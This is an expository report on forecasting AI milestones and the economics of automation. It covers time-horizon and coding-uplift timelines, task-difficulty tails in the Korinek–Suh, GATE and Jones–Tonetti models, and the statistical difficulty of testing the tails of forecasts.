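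In the AI Futures Model's published sensitivity analysis, the date of the Automated Coder is most sensitive to r, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", and also depends strongly on the present doubling time and the required horizon. In a note on a simpler model, METR objects that r alone can shift the forecast by two decades. The simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, partly because complicated models can depend more on their assumptions and are harder to understand.

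When r is set to 1, the forecast date still depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, this change delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Then replacing the long-run doubling time with the recent one of four months moved it earlier, to 2030. A reader who set r to 1 on the model's website got 2042.

Raising the same parameter, r, also lengthens takeoff, mainly by delaying it until a period when compute grows more slowly. When the METR researcher raised r from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, tested whether this effect was direct. Setting r to 0.99 put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence four years and two months later. He then reset r and lengthened the present doubling time until the Automated Coder arrived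 at almost the same date, and takeoff took equally long. The biggest influence on takeoff itself is how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

### Why the late dates spread out

In Lifland's December forecast, the model's 90th percentile was more than thirty years after its median. Task-length requirements of 125 years can't explain this gap alone, since they add only a few years if the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months. The forecast also includes an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and other inputs, which delays harder milestones most, as Whitfill and colleagues found.

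Suppose, in the example, that the growth rate of effective compute halves after two years, so every later doubling takes twice as long as it otherwise would. The wait for a 125-year horizon rises from 2.8 years to 3.7 if doublings get shorter, from 6 to 10 if they stay equal, and from 15 to 28 if they get longer. The same slowdown therefore adds between less than a year and 13 years, depending on the assumed trend in doubling times.

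Kokotajlo, like Lifland, then used his judgement to widen the late end of his forecast. The resulting December forecast gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, an outcome that would be nearly impossible if r were certain to be 0.9 and compute kept growing.

### How firm is the starting point?

Errors in the measured horizon matter much less than the choice of r. According to METR's March 2026 note, these errors arise because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, an outcome that METR's fitted curve treats as almost impossible. Those failures flatten the curve, which raises the estimated 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

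| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, small for most others | mostly lower |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower (0–60% possible) | perhaps 20% higher (0–50% possible) |

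The choice of tasks matters more than any of these, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 12, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that is only 13 months of progress.

The new tasks show how much the measured task length depends on the test. If it had grown from 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 70 hours by November, but the best result on the new tasks was 27 hours. Progress may not have slowed, since the tasks are different and the March note had already given reasons to think 12 hours was too high.

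The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final estimates. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But 10% is large for the dispute about r, because the AI 2027 curve predicts a change of the same size from one doubling to the next.

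ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If METR did, long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. While the best systems' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, they would have grown unusually fast even if the underlying ability improved at a constant rate. A forecaster could mistake that for a trend of shortening doubling times.

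### The gap between the test and the job

A model that can complete long tasks in METR's tests may not be able to complete long tasks at work. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

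The size of the gap on ordinary work is hard to establish, but one estimate is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

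These ratios are rough because Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the same models, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, but it has published less data of this kind.

If the gap stays at a factor of 33 to 41, it equals just over five doublings, or about a year and a half. A forecast can allow for that by requiring a longer test horizon. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend would predict, and a fixed allowance can't cover a gap that keeps widening. Going from 12 minutes to a working year takes 13.3 doublings, or four years at 3.6 months each. If horizons on real work double half as fast, it takes eight years. A few months of data from one company can't establish a lasting rate,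 but they make it risky to apply an r estimated from test tasks to real jobs.

### What the forecasters changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's April update kept the time-horizon method. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5, because newly tested models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

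By August they preferred a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about r. They now rely most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

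months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift that corresponds to the milestone. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

This requirement has a much shorter tail. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, and raising it to 200 adds 17 months. But the estimate of today's uplift is now the weak point. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which may be too high. The Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

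Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gave a similar date to the other two methods, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same three people chose the inputs and each method feeds into the same model. Their overall forecasts also still disagreed widely about the late end:

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
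|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are within 26 months of each other, while the 90th percentiles span 40 years. Lifland's 90th percentile was about 15 years earlier than in December, but still four decades after his median.

The next surprise was that AI sped up research earlier than expected. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled from all causes, though it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The assessment led the forecasters to conclude that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical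 rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report that even Kokotajlo's August settings had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and every author now expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The February date comes from a few per cent of the original simulations, so it depends on the shape of the August forecast's fast tail, and nobody had more reason to trust that tail than the slow one. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence for the 1.7,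 because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

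## Do the last hard tasks decide growth and wages?

Growth and wages on the way to full automation depend on how much work people still have to do at each stage, which in turn depends on the task-difficulty tail. Knowing the date of full automation therefore wouldn't be enough to predict either. Economists have built several models around the tail, with very different results for how much the last few per cent of tasks matter.

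### What keeps wages up in Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the compute they need. In their model, the frontier of automation moves up this ranking at a steady exponential rate. Machines and people are equally good at every task behind the frontier, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. The tasks are much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. New jobs combine the same small tasks in new ways, so the list of tasks never grows.

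The tasks complement one another, which means that more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. While labour is scarce, output is

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital (including the machines), L is labour and A is productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Any value below 1 makes the tasks complements, and Korinek and Suh use 0.5.

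Labour stays scarce as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour:

K / Φ > L / (1 − Φ)

Automation spreads capital over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. If it goes far enough, the remaining tasks can't usefully employ all the workers, so some go back to work that machines can also do. Wages then fall to what a unit of capital earns. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and machines do 61% of tasks. If capital stayed at that level, wages would reach this floor, about 64% below the starting wage, once machines could do 82% of tasks.

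So wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Only investment that adds capital fast enough to keep labour scarce can prevent this. The point at which labour stops being scarce doesn't depend on how strongly the tasks complement one another, because σ doesn't appear in the condition.

### A tail that ends and a tail that doesn't

Two of Korinek and Suh's scenarios spread tasks evenly over a logarithmic scale of difficulty up to a maximum, which machines reach after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after 5 in the aggressive one. The dates come from neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In the baseline scenario, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before full automation. In the aggressive one, they collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both, but wages stay at the floor. Higher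 saving could delay the collapse but not prevent it, because labour can't be scarce once machines can do every task.

In the business-as-usual scenario, where task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution with no upper limit, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate, λg. Here g is the growth rate of the automation frontier, and λ measures how quickly tasks become rarer as difficulty rises, so a higher λ means a thinner tail.

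Proposition 7 in the paper gives the long-run result. It compares λg with the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing:

G = (A − ρ − δ) / η

The rate rises with productivity, A, and falls with people's impatience to consume, ρ, the depreciation of capital, δ, and their reluctance to accept lower consumption now for more later, η. With Korinek and Suh's values, G is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2, or 0.18. There are then three possible outcomes:

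- If λg is at most (1 − σ)G, which is 0.09, wages grow at λg / (1 − σ).
- If λg is between 0.09 and 0.18, wages grow at (G − λg) / σ.
- If λg is above 0.18, wages fall to the floor and stay there.

| Rate at which the remaining tasks shrink (λg) | Time for half of them to go | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 69 years | 2% a year |
| 0.09 a year | 7.7 years | 18% a year |
| 0.15 a year | 4.6 years | 6% a year |
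| 0.20 a year | 3.5 years | none, after a collapse |

When automation is slow, capital is plentiful and the tasks that only people can do hold output back. Faster automation eases that bottleneck and raises wages. Above an automation rate of 0.09, capital becomes the constraint, and further automation reduces wage growth. At 0.15, output grows by 18% a year and wages by only 6%, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero even though wages rise forever. (In the March 2024 version of the proposition, labour's share converges to one in this range, apparently a slip for capital's share.) Above 0.18, capital can't keep up as people crowd into the remaining tasks.

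An endless tail is therefore not enough to protect wages. In the earlier Pareto example, each OOM of compute halved the share of tasks still out of reach. If compute grows by one OOM a year, λg is 0.69, almost four times the threshold above which wages collapse. At that pace, wages could keep rising only if each OOM automated no more than about 16% of the remaining tasks. For business as usual, each OOM would have to automate only about 1%. Growth in training compute is only a rough guide to g, since Korinek and Suh define difficulty by the compute needed to perform a task. But the gap between the example's 50% and the 16% limit is large.

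The thresholds also depend on the assumed return to capital. Lowering A from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces them to 0.04 and 0.08, so a tail of 0.15, which was thick enough for wages to rise, would now be too thin.

### When wages collapse and recover

In a fourth scenario, machines take over many tasks within a few years, but an endless tail of harder ones remains. These tasks may stay with humans for legal or cultural reasons, not only technical ones. Wages collapse at first, much as in the aggressive scenario, because capital hasn't had time to accumulate. But investment continues, and by about year 9 there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, so wages start rising.

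In this scenario, wages could collapse, depending on the speed of the first wave, and the tail determines whether they then recover. In the early years, no one could tell from wages alone whether a recovery was coming.

Several extensions of the model can override the effect of the tail. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital eventually stops accumulating. With a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, despite the endless tail. Automating research has the opposite effect because it raises productivity, so wages can grow without limit even if they have fallen to the return on capital. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together.

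People also differ in the hardest task they can do. When Korinek and Suh allow for this, an endless tail can produce rising wages for a shrinking group at the top, while everyone whose skills machines have matched earns only the return on capital. The wage that grows forever in Proposition 7 might then go to very few people.

A society could also create a tail deliberately, by reserving work such as judging or the priesthood for people. Korinek and Suh calculate that wages grow fastest if governments hold λg at 0.09. In their baseline AGI scenario, this means restricting automation from about year 14. The restriction sacrifices little output at first, but eventually it sacrifices nearly all the output that full automation would have brought.

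### GATE assumes that the tail ends

Epoch AI's GATE model also starts from compute and complementary tasks. Its automation function has three pieces. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting value, f₀, until effective compute comes within Δ orders of magnitude of the requirement for full automation, T. It then rises by the same amount with each OOM:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

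Once C reaches T, the share stays at 100%. The default for T is 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ taken from Cotra's anchors. GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, while Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so the same number is a more demanding threshold in GATE.

The default starting share is 10%. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI sets Δ at 55% of the distance from there to T, or almost 6 OOMs. The share starts rising at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and each OOM after that adds 15 percentage points, so the last tenth of tasks needs no more OOMs of extra compute than any other tenth. This is the same even spread as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, with no Pareto tail.

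Raising T to 10⁴¹ while keeping the 55% moves the end of automation up by 4.5 orders of magnitude but its start by only 2. This makes the hard tasks harder and, to a lesser extent, the easy ones too. Changing only the hardest tasks would require a different function. Epoch AI chose the current one for simplicity and notes that the framework can accommodate any function.

GATE then turns compute into "digital workers", AI systems that perform tasks alongside people. Human labour grows slowly, but the number of digital workers can grow as fast as investment adds chips and improves algorithms. This is the model's main source of growth.

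### How much of GATE's growth comes before the end?

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with default settings, growth in world output may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call "explosive growth", requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

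They therefore tried a more cautious version in which companies do less research because they capture only part of its benefit, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't move to other tasks when machines take over theirs. In this version, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the peak rates in East Asia in the twentieth century, and it became explosive only around full automation.

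So growth several times faster than today's doesn't require automating the last tasks, even in the cautious version, but growth above 30% does. To sustain growth of 12% a year, the economy would have to keep automating tasks. In the cautious version, unlimited digital workers on 40% of tasks could only roughly double output, because everyone else would still be doing the same work at the same pace. At 12% a year, output would double in about six years.

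In the model, growth before full automation also depends on whether investors expect AI to automate the last tasks. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho explain that the prospect of capturing much of this through full automation justifies enormous investment beforehand. The model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, far more than actual spending. In the cautious version, investors initially see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, which cuts the starting investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Automation continues past that point, and by the time AI can do 40% of tasks, investors know that full automation is coming. The 12% growth at the 40% stage therefore doesn't show what would happen if the hard tasks remained out of reach, or if investors still feared that they would.

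Epoch AI states that GATE assumes any task can be automated with enough compute and innovation. Epoch AI adds in the documentation that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and aren't forecasts by Epoch AI. The high-level patterns in those outputs are more reliable than the specific numbers.

In a review of GATE published by Epoch AI, an economist objects that the model fixes how strongly tasks complement one another. AI that does routine work for experienced staff makes them more valuable, but a later system might manage or replace them. If complementarity changed in this way, or differed greatly across the economy, many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold. The reviewer also asks what happens if automation creates new tasks for people, such as taking part in medical trials for drugs designed by AI. If new tasks kept appearing, the economy might never reach the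 100% automation built into the model.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks GATE's assumptions effectively leave out AI that works much faster or better than people. Such AI might build chip factories more quickly or find a way around the existing supply chain. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely.

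### The case for weak links

Many economists doubt that partial automation could speed up growth so much. If tasks are complements, production is limited by the task that improves most slowly. This is related to Baumol's cost disease, in which the slow-improving parts of an economy absorb more and more of its spending as everything else gets cheaper. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI in 2019. They concluded that bottlenecks could hold growth down even with extensive automation, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

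Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, meaning the tasks that limit total output.

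Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third of the economy, and automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

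The result is very sensitive to σ. GATE's default corresponds to a σ of 0.606, about twice Jones and Tonetti's value. The table shows what their formula gives with the elasticities from all three models.

| Share of costs automated | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | σ = 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | σ = 0.606 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 35 |
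| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,200 |

If machines do 90% of the work for free, the economy ends up less than three times as rich as before with the lowest elasticity and 35 times as rich with the highest. Much of the disagreement about growth before full automation could therefore come from this one parameter, even if everyone agreed about the tail.

The evidence for σ is indirect. Epoch AI based GATE's default on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that this elasticity isn't the same as the one between tasks, because firms can also respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks. That response makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are, so the default may be too high. But Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in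 GATE.

### Does it matter whether the last task goes?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation of both goods production and research. They compare an economy where machines eventually do every task with one where 3% of tasks always need people. In an intermediate case, machines can never do every task, but the share left to people shrinks towards zero.

If machines improve at the same pace as in US private business since 1950, the three futures are indistinguishable for 75 years. Growth rises slowly to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but if 3% of tasks are left to people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

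The end of the tail matters much sooner if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model leaves out physical limits, so an infinite income only means that it has stopped being realistic by then. In the intermediate case, growth also explodes, even though some work always needs people. As in Korinek and Suh's model, the result depends on how fast the share of work that needs people shrinks, not only on whether it ever reaches zero.

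The last tasks also determine how income is split between labour and capital, even though they make almost no difference to growth for decades. With full automation, capital's share rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that only human work is scarce. In the intermediate case, capital's share settles at a little over a third.

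Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and one input is especially uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Its answers imply that machines did 33% of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From this they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation advanced half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that figure falls to 0.1 points. The slow acceleration in the first simulation therefore depends partly on ChatGPT's estimates of when tasks were automated.

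### Replies to the weak-links argument

Critics mostly accept that tasks are complements but expect the weak links to disappear faster. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Its prediction is higher mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier. Neither figure depends on whether the very last task is ever automated.

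*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) identifies features of Jones and Tonetti's model that could make it too pessimistic. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but in practice companies have the strongest incentive to work on whatever is holding production back. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it has only one general stock of ideas. And it leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey acknowledges that suggesting changes to the model is far easier than building one that includes them.

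In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), other researchers model an incentive close to the one Coey describes. Machines in the model get better at a task as they accumulate data on it. When tasks are complements, investment goes to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing until, in the limit, machines do everything. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, investment could instead go to the few where machines were already productive, and automation might stall. Strong complementarity slows growth at any given level of automation but also makes the remaining tasks more profitable to automate.

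For growth, too, the speed of automation can matter more than its completeness. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite in finite time despite bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough.

Some unautomated tasks might not limit growth. The economist Pascual Restrepo defines a bottleneck as a task whose output or marginal value must rise without limit for the economy to grow without limit. Energy production might qualify, but live theatre probably doesn't, since an economy could keep growing with a fixed number of performances. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that in Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Humans could then keep doing a long tail of other tasks without limiting growth.

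Two papers dispute that every bottleneck will disappear. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, which is often much harder for machines than for people. If computing resources are limited, people can keep some essential physical jobs because automating them would take too much computing, even if the amount is finite. If computing resources grow forever, people keep such jobs only if no amount of computing could automate at least one essential physical task, which is a much stronger assumption.

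*Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead argues that the last weak link is checking what AI has done. Even if machines do 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, prevents infinite growth. But an economy could become very rich before reaching that limit. If oversight accounts for 1% of costs, Jones and Tonetti's formula allows output to rise about sevenfold with their elasticity and about 1,200-fold with GATE's.

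## Can the far tail of a forecast be tested?

Growth and wages in the economic models depend on tasks that AI can't yet do, and the late dates in a timeline model depend on compute requirements that no training run has reached. Today's data can help us choose between two assumptions about the tail only if they also have different implications for today's AI, and often they don't.

### Curves that match and then part

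Epoch AI built this problem into GATE as an optional setting. By default, investors in the model know exactly how much effective compute each share of tasks needs. With the setting on, they assign probabilities to several possible curves, usually five. All the curves follow the same path at first. One continues to 100% of tasks, and the others level off at ceilings the user chooses. Until one of them levels off, no observation could favour one curve over another.

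Suppose investors give a 20% chance to each of five automation curves, four with ceilings at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of tasks and one with no ceiling. While AI can do less than 30% of tasks, they can't learn from its progress where automation will stop. When it passes 30%, they rule out the first curve and give the other four 25% each. When it passes 50%, three curves remain, with a one-in-three chance each. With GATE's default settings, these investors could watch automation increase for almost 4 OOMs and still put the chance of full automation at only one in three.

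Epoch AI assumes that the true curve always reaches 100%, because it built the model to study the transition to full automation. So in every simulation, investors' confidence in full automation can only rise. This assumption is useful for studying how fear of a ceiling affects investment, but the model can't represent a world in which automation does stop short of 100%.

The table compares GATE's even spread of tasks with a Pareto tail in which each order of magnitude automates a fifth of the remaining tasks. Real curves would be harder to tell apart, because measurements are noisy and progress can slow gradually.

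| OOMs since automation began to rise | Share automated, even spread | Share automated, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% |
| 3 | 55% | 54% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 85% | 71% |
| 6 | 100% | 76% |

The curves differ by at most about three percentage points over the first 3 OOMs, a gap that a survey of tasks could easily miss. But one curve reaches full automation at 6 OOMs, while the other doesn't reach 99% until about 20.

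### What we learn when the milestone doesn't arrive

For a single unknown threshold, the evidence comes from training runs that fall short. If runs reach some level without producing the milestone, the forecaster removes the probability below that level and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100% again:

P(R > r | R > c) = P(R > r) / P(R > c)

Here R is the requirement and c is the level reached, both as powers of ten. This assumes the runs used methods that could have worked.

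The forecaster can then work out how much further there is to go, on average:

M(c) = E[R − c | R > c] = (area under P(R > r) to the right of c) / P(R > c)

Statisticians call this the mean excess. It rises with c for a heavy tail, falls for a light one and stays constant for an exponential one, as *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) explains.

We can calculate it for the earlier toy model, which has a median requirement of 10³⁶ effective FLOP and either a thin normal tail or a heavy Student-t tail. We add a third case, an exponential tail with the same median and upper quartile. In each case, d is the number of OOMs by which training runs have passed the median.

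With the exponential tail, each further OOM removes the same proportion of the remaining probability. However far training runs have gone, the remaining tail has the same distribution as the original, so M is always 2.9 OOMs.

The normal tail falls faster the further out we go. Its mean excess is

M = 3φ(d/3) / (1 − Φ(d/3)) − d

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. For large d, this is close to 9/d, so it shrinks towards zero.

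For the heavy tail, the chance of exceeding the median by more than d is ½(1 − d/√(12.3 + d²)). The area under that curve beyond d is ½(√(12.3 + d²) − d), and dividing the area by the chance gives

M = √(12.3 + d²)

Far past the median, the expected remaining distance is almost equal to d, the distance already covered since the median.

| Level reached without the milestone | Expected OOMs left, normal tail | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
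|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10³⁹ | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 10⁴² | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 10⁴⁵ | 0.8 | 2.9 | 9.7 |

If training runs had just reached 10³⁶ without producing the milestone, the three forecasters would expect to wait another five to seven years at the toy model's pace of half an OOM a year. They would give the next OOM a 26% to 29% chance of producing it. If runs reached 10⁴⁵ without success, the forecaster with the normal tail would expect to wait less than two more years and give the next OOM a 68% chance, while the one with the heavy tail would expect to wait about 19 years and give it a 17% chance. Both would have updated correctly on the same failures, but the first would expect a shorter wait than at 10³⁶ and the second a longer one.

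People sometimes reason that the longer something has taken, the longer it will probably still take. Lindy's law applies the same reasoning to how long a technology will last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that if expected remaining life is always proportional to current age, lifetimes must follow a power law, which has a heavy tail. Anyone who applies the rule to AI has therefore assumed a heavy tail. Whether a tail is heavy also depends on the unit, since an exponential tail in orders of magnitude of FLOP is a power law in FLOP.

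The expected remaining distance doesn't exist for the heaviest tails. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) defines this quantity, the mean excess, only for distributions with a finite mean, which excludes the Cauchy. A forecaster with a Cauchy tail could use the median remaining distance instead, which is about equal to the distance already covered when far from the centre.

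Even a small initial probability of "never" affects what forecasters should conclude from failure. If two of the forecasters had initially put 5% on the milestone being impossible at any scale, then after failures up to 10⁴⁵, the one with the normal tail would raise this to about 97%, because the failures would have ruled out almost all the finite requirements that forecaster considered plausible. The one with the heavy tail would raise it to only 61%, because a somewhat higher requirement would still be a plausible explanation.

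### Why scoring forecasts doesn't settle the question

Another approach is to wait for outcomes and compare forecasts using a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty based on what happened. The logarithmic score, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster assigned to the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

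Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast can have far too heavy a tail and still achieve almost the best possible expected score. This holds for every proper scoring rule, provided the expected scores are finite.

A forecast can be badly wrong about the far tail and still score almost as well as the true one. Suppose the toy model's normal distribution is correct, and a rival forecast gives 99.9% weight to that distribution and 0.1% to a heavy-tailed one. The rival overstates the probability of a requirement above 10⁵⁶ by a factor of more than half a million. But its density is never less than 99.9% of the true one, so its expected logarithmic score is worse by at most 0.001. Even at that limit, the evidence would favour the true forecast by 20 to 1, on average, only after about 3,000 independent outcomes. A smaller heavy-tailed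 share would shrink the difference in score further, but the far tail would still decline just as slowly.

Asking forecasters to describe the tail's heaviness with a single number doesn't help. A mixture of distributions is ultimately as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component, even if that component has a weight of one in a million. As the weight rises from zero, the correct answer jumps but expected scores change gradually. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that, as a result, no scoring function can reward the correct answer in every case. Allen, Koh and colleagues found in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem either.

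Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high percentiles are easier to assess than the ultimate shape of a tail. If a forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts, about ten outcomes should fall beyond the 90th percentile. Checking the 99.9th percentile the same way would take thousands of forecasts.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters by how well they anticipated extreme events can reward bad forecasts, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and another always predicted the overall average. A third, the "extremist", also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

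| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

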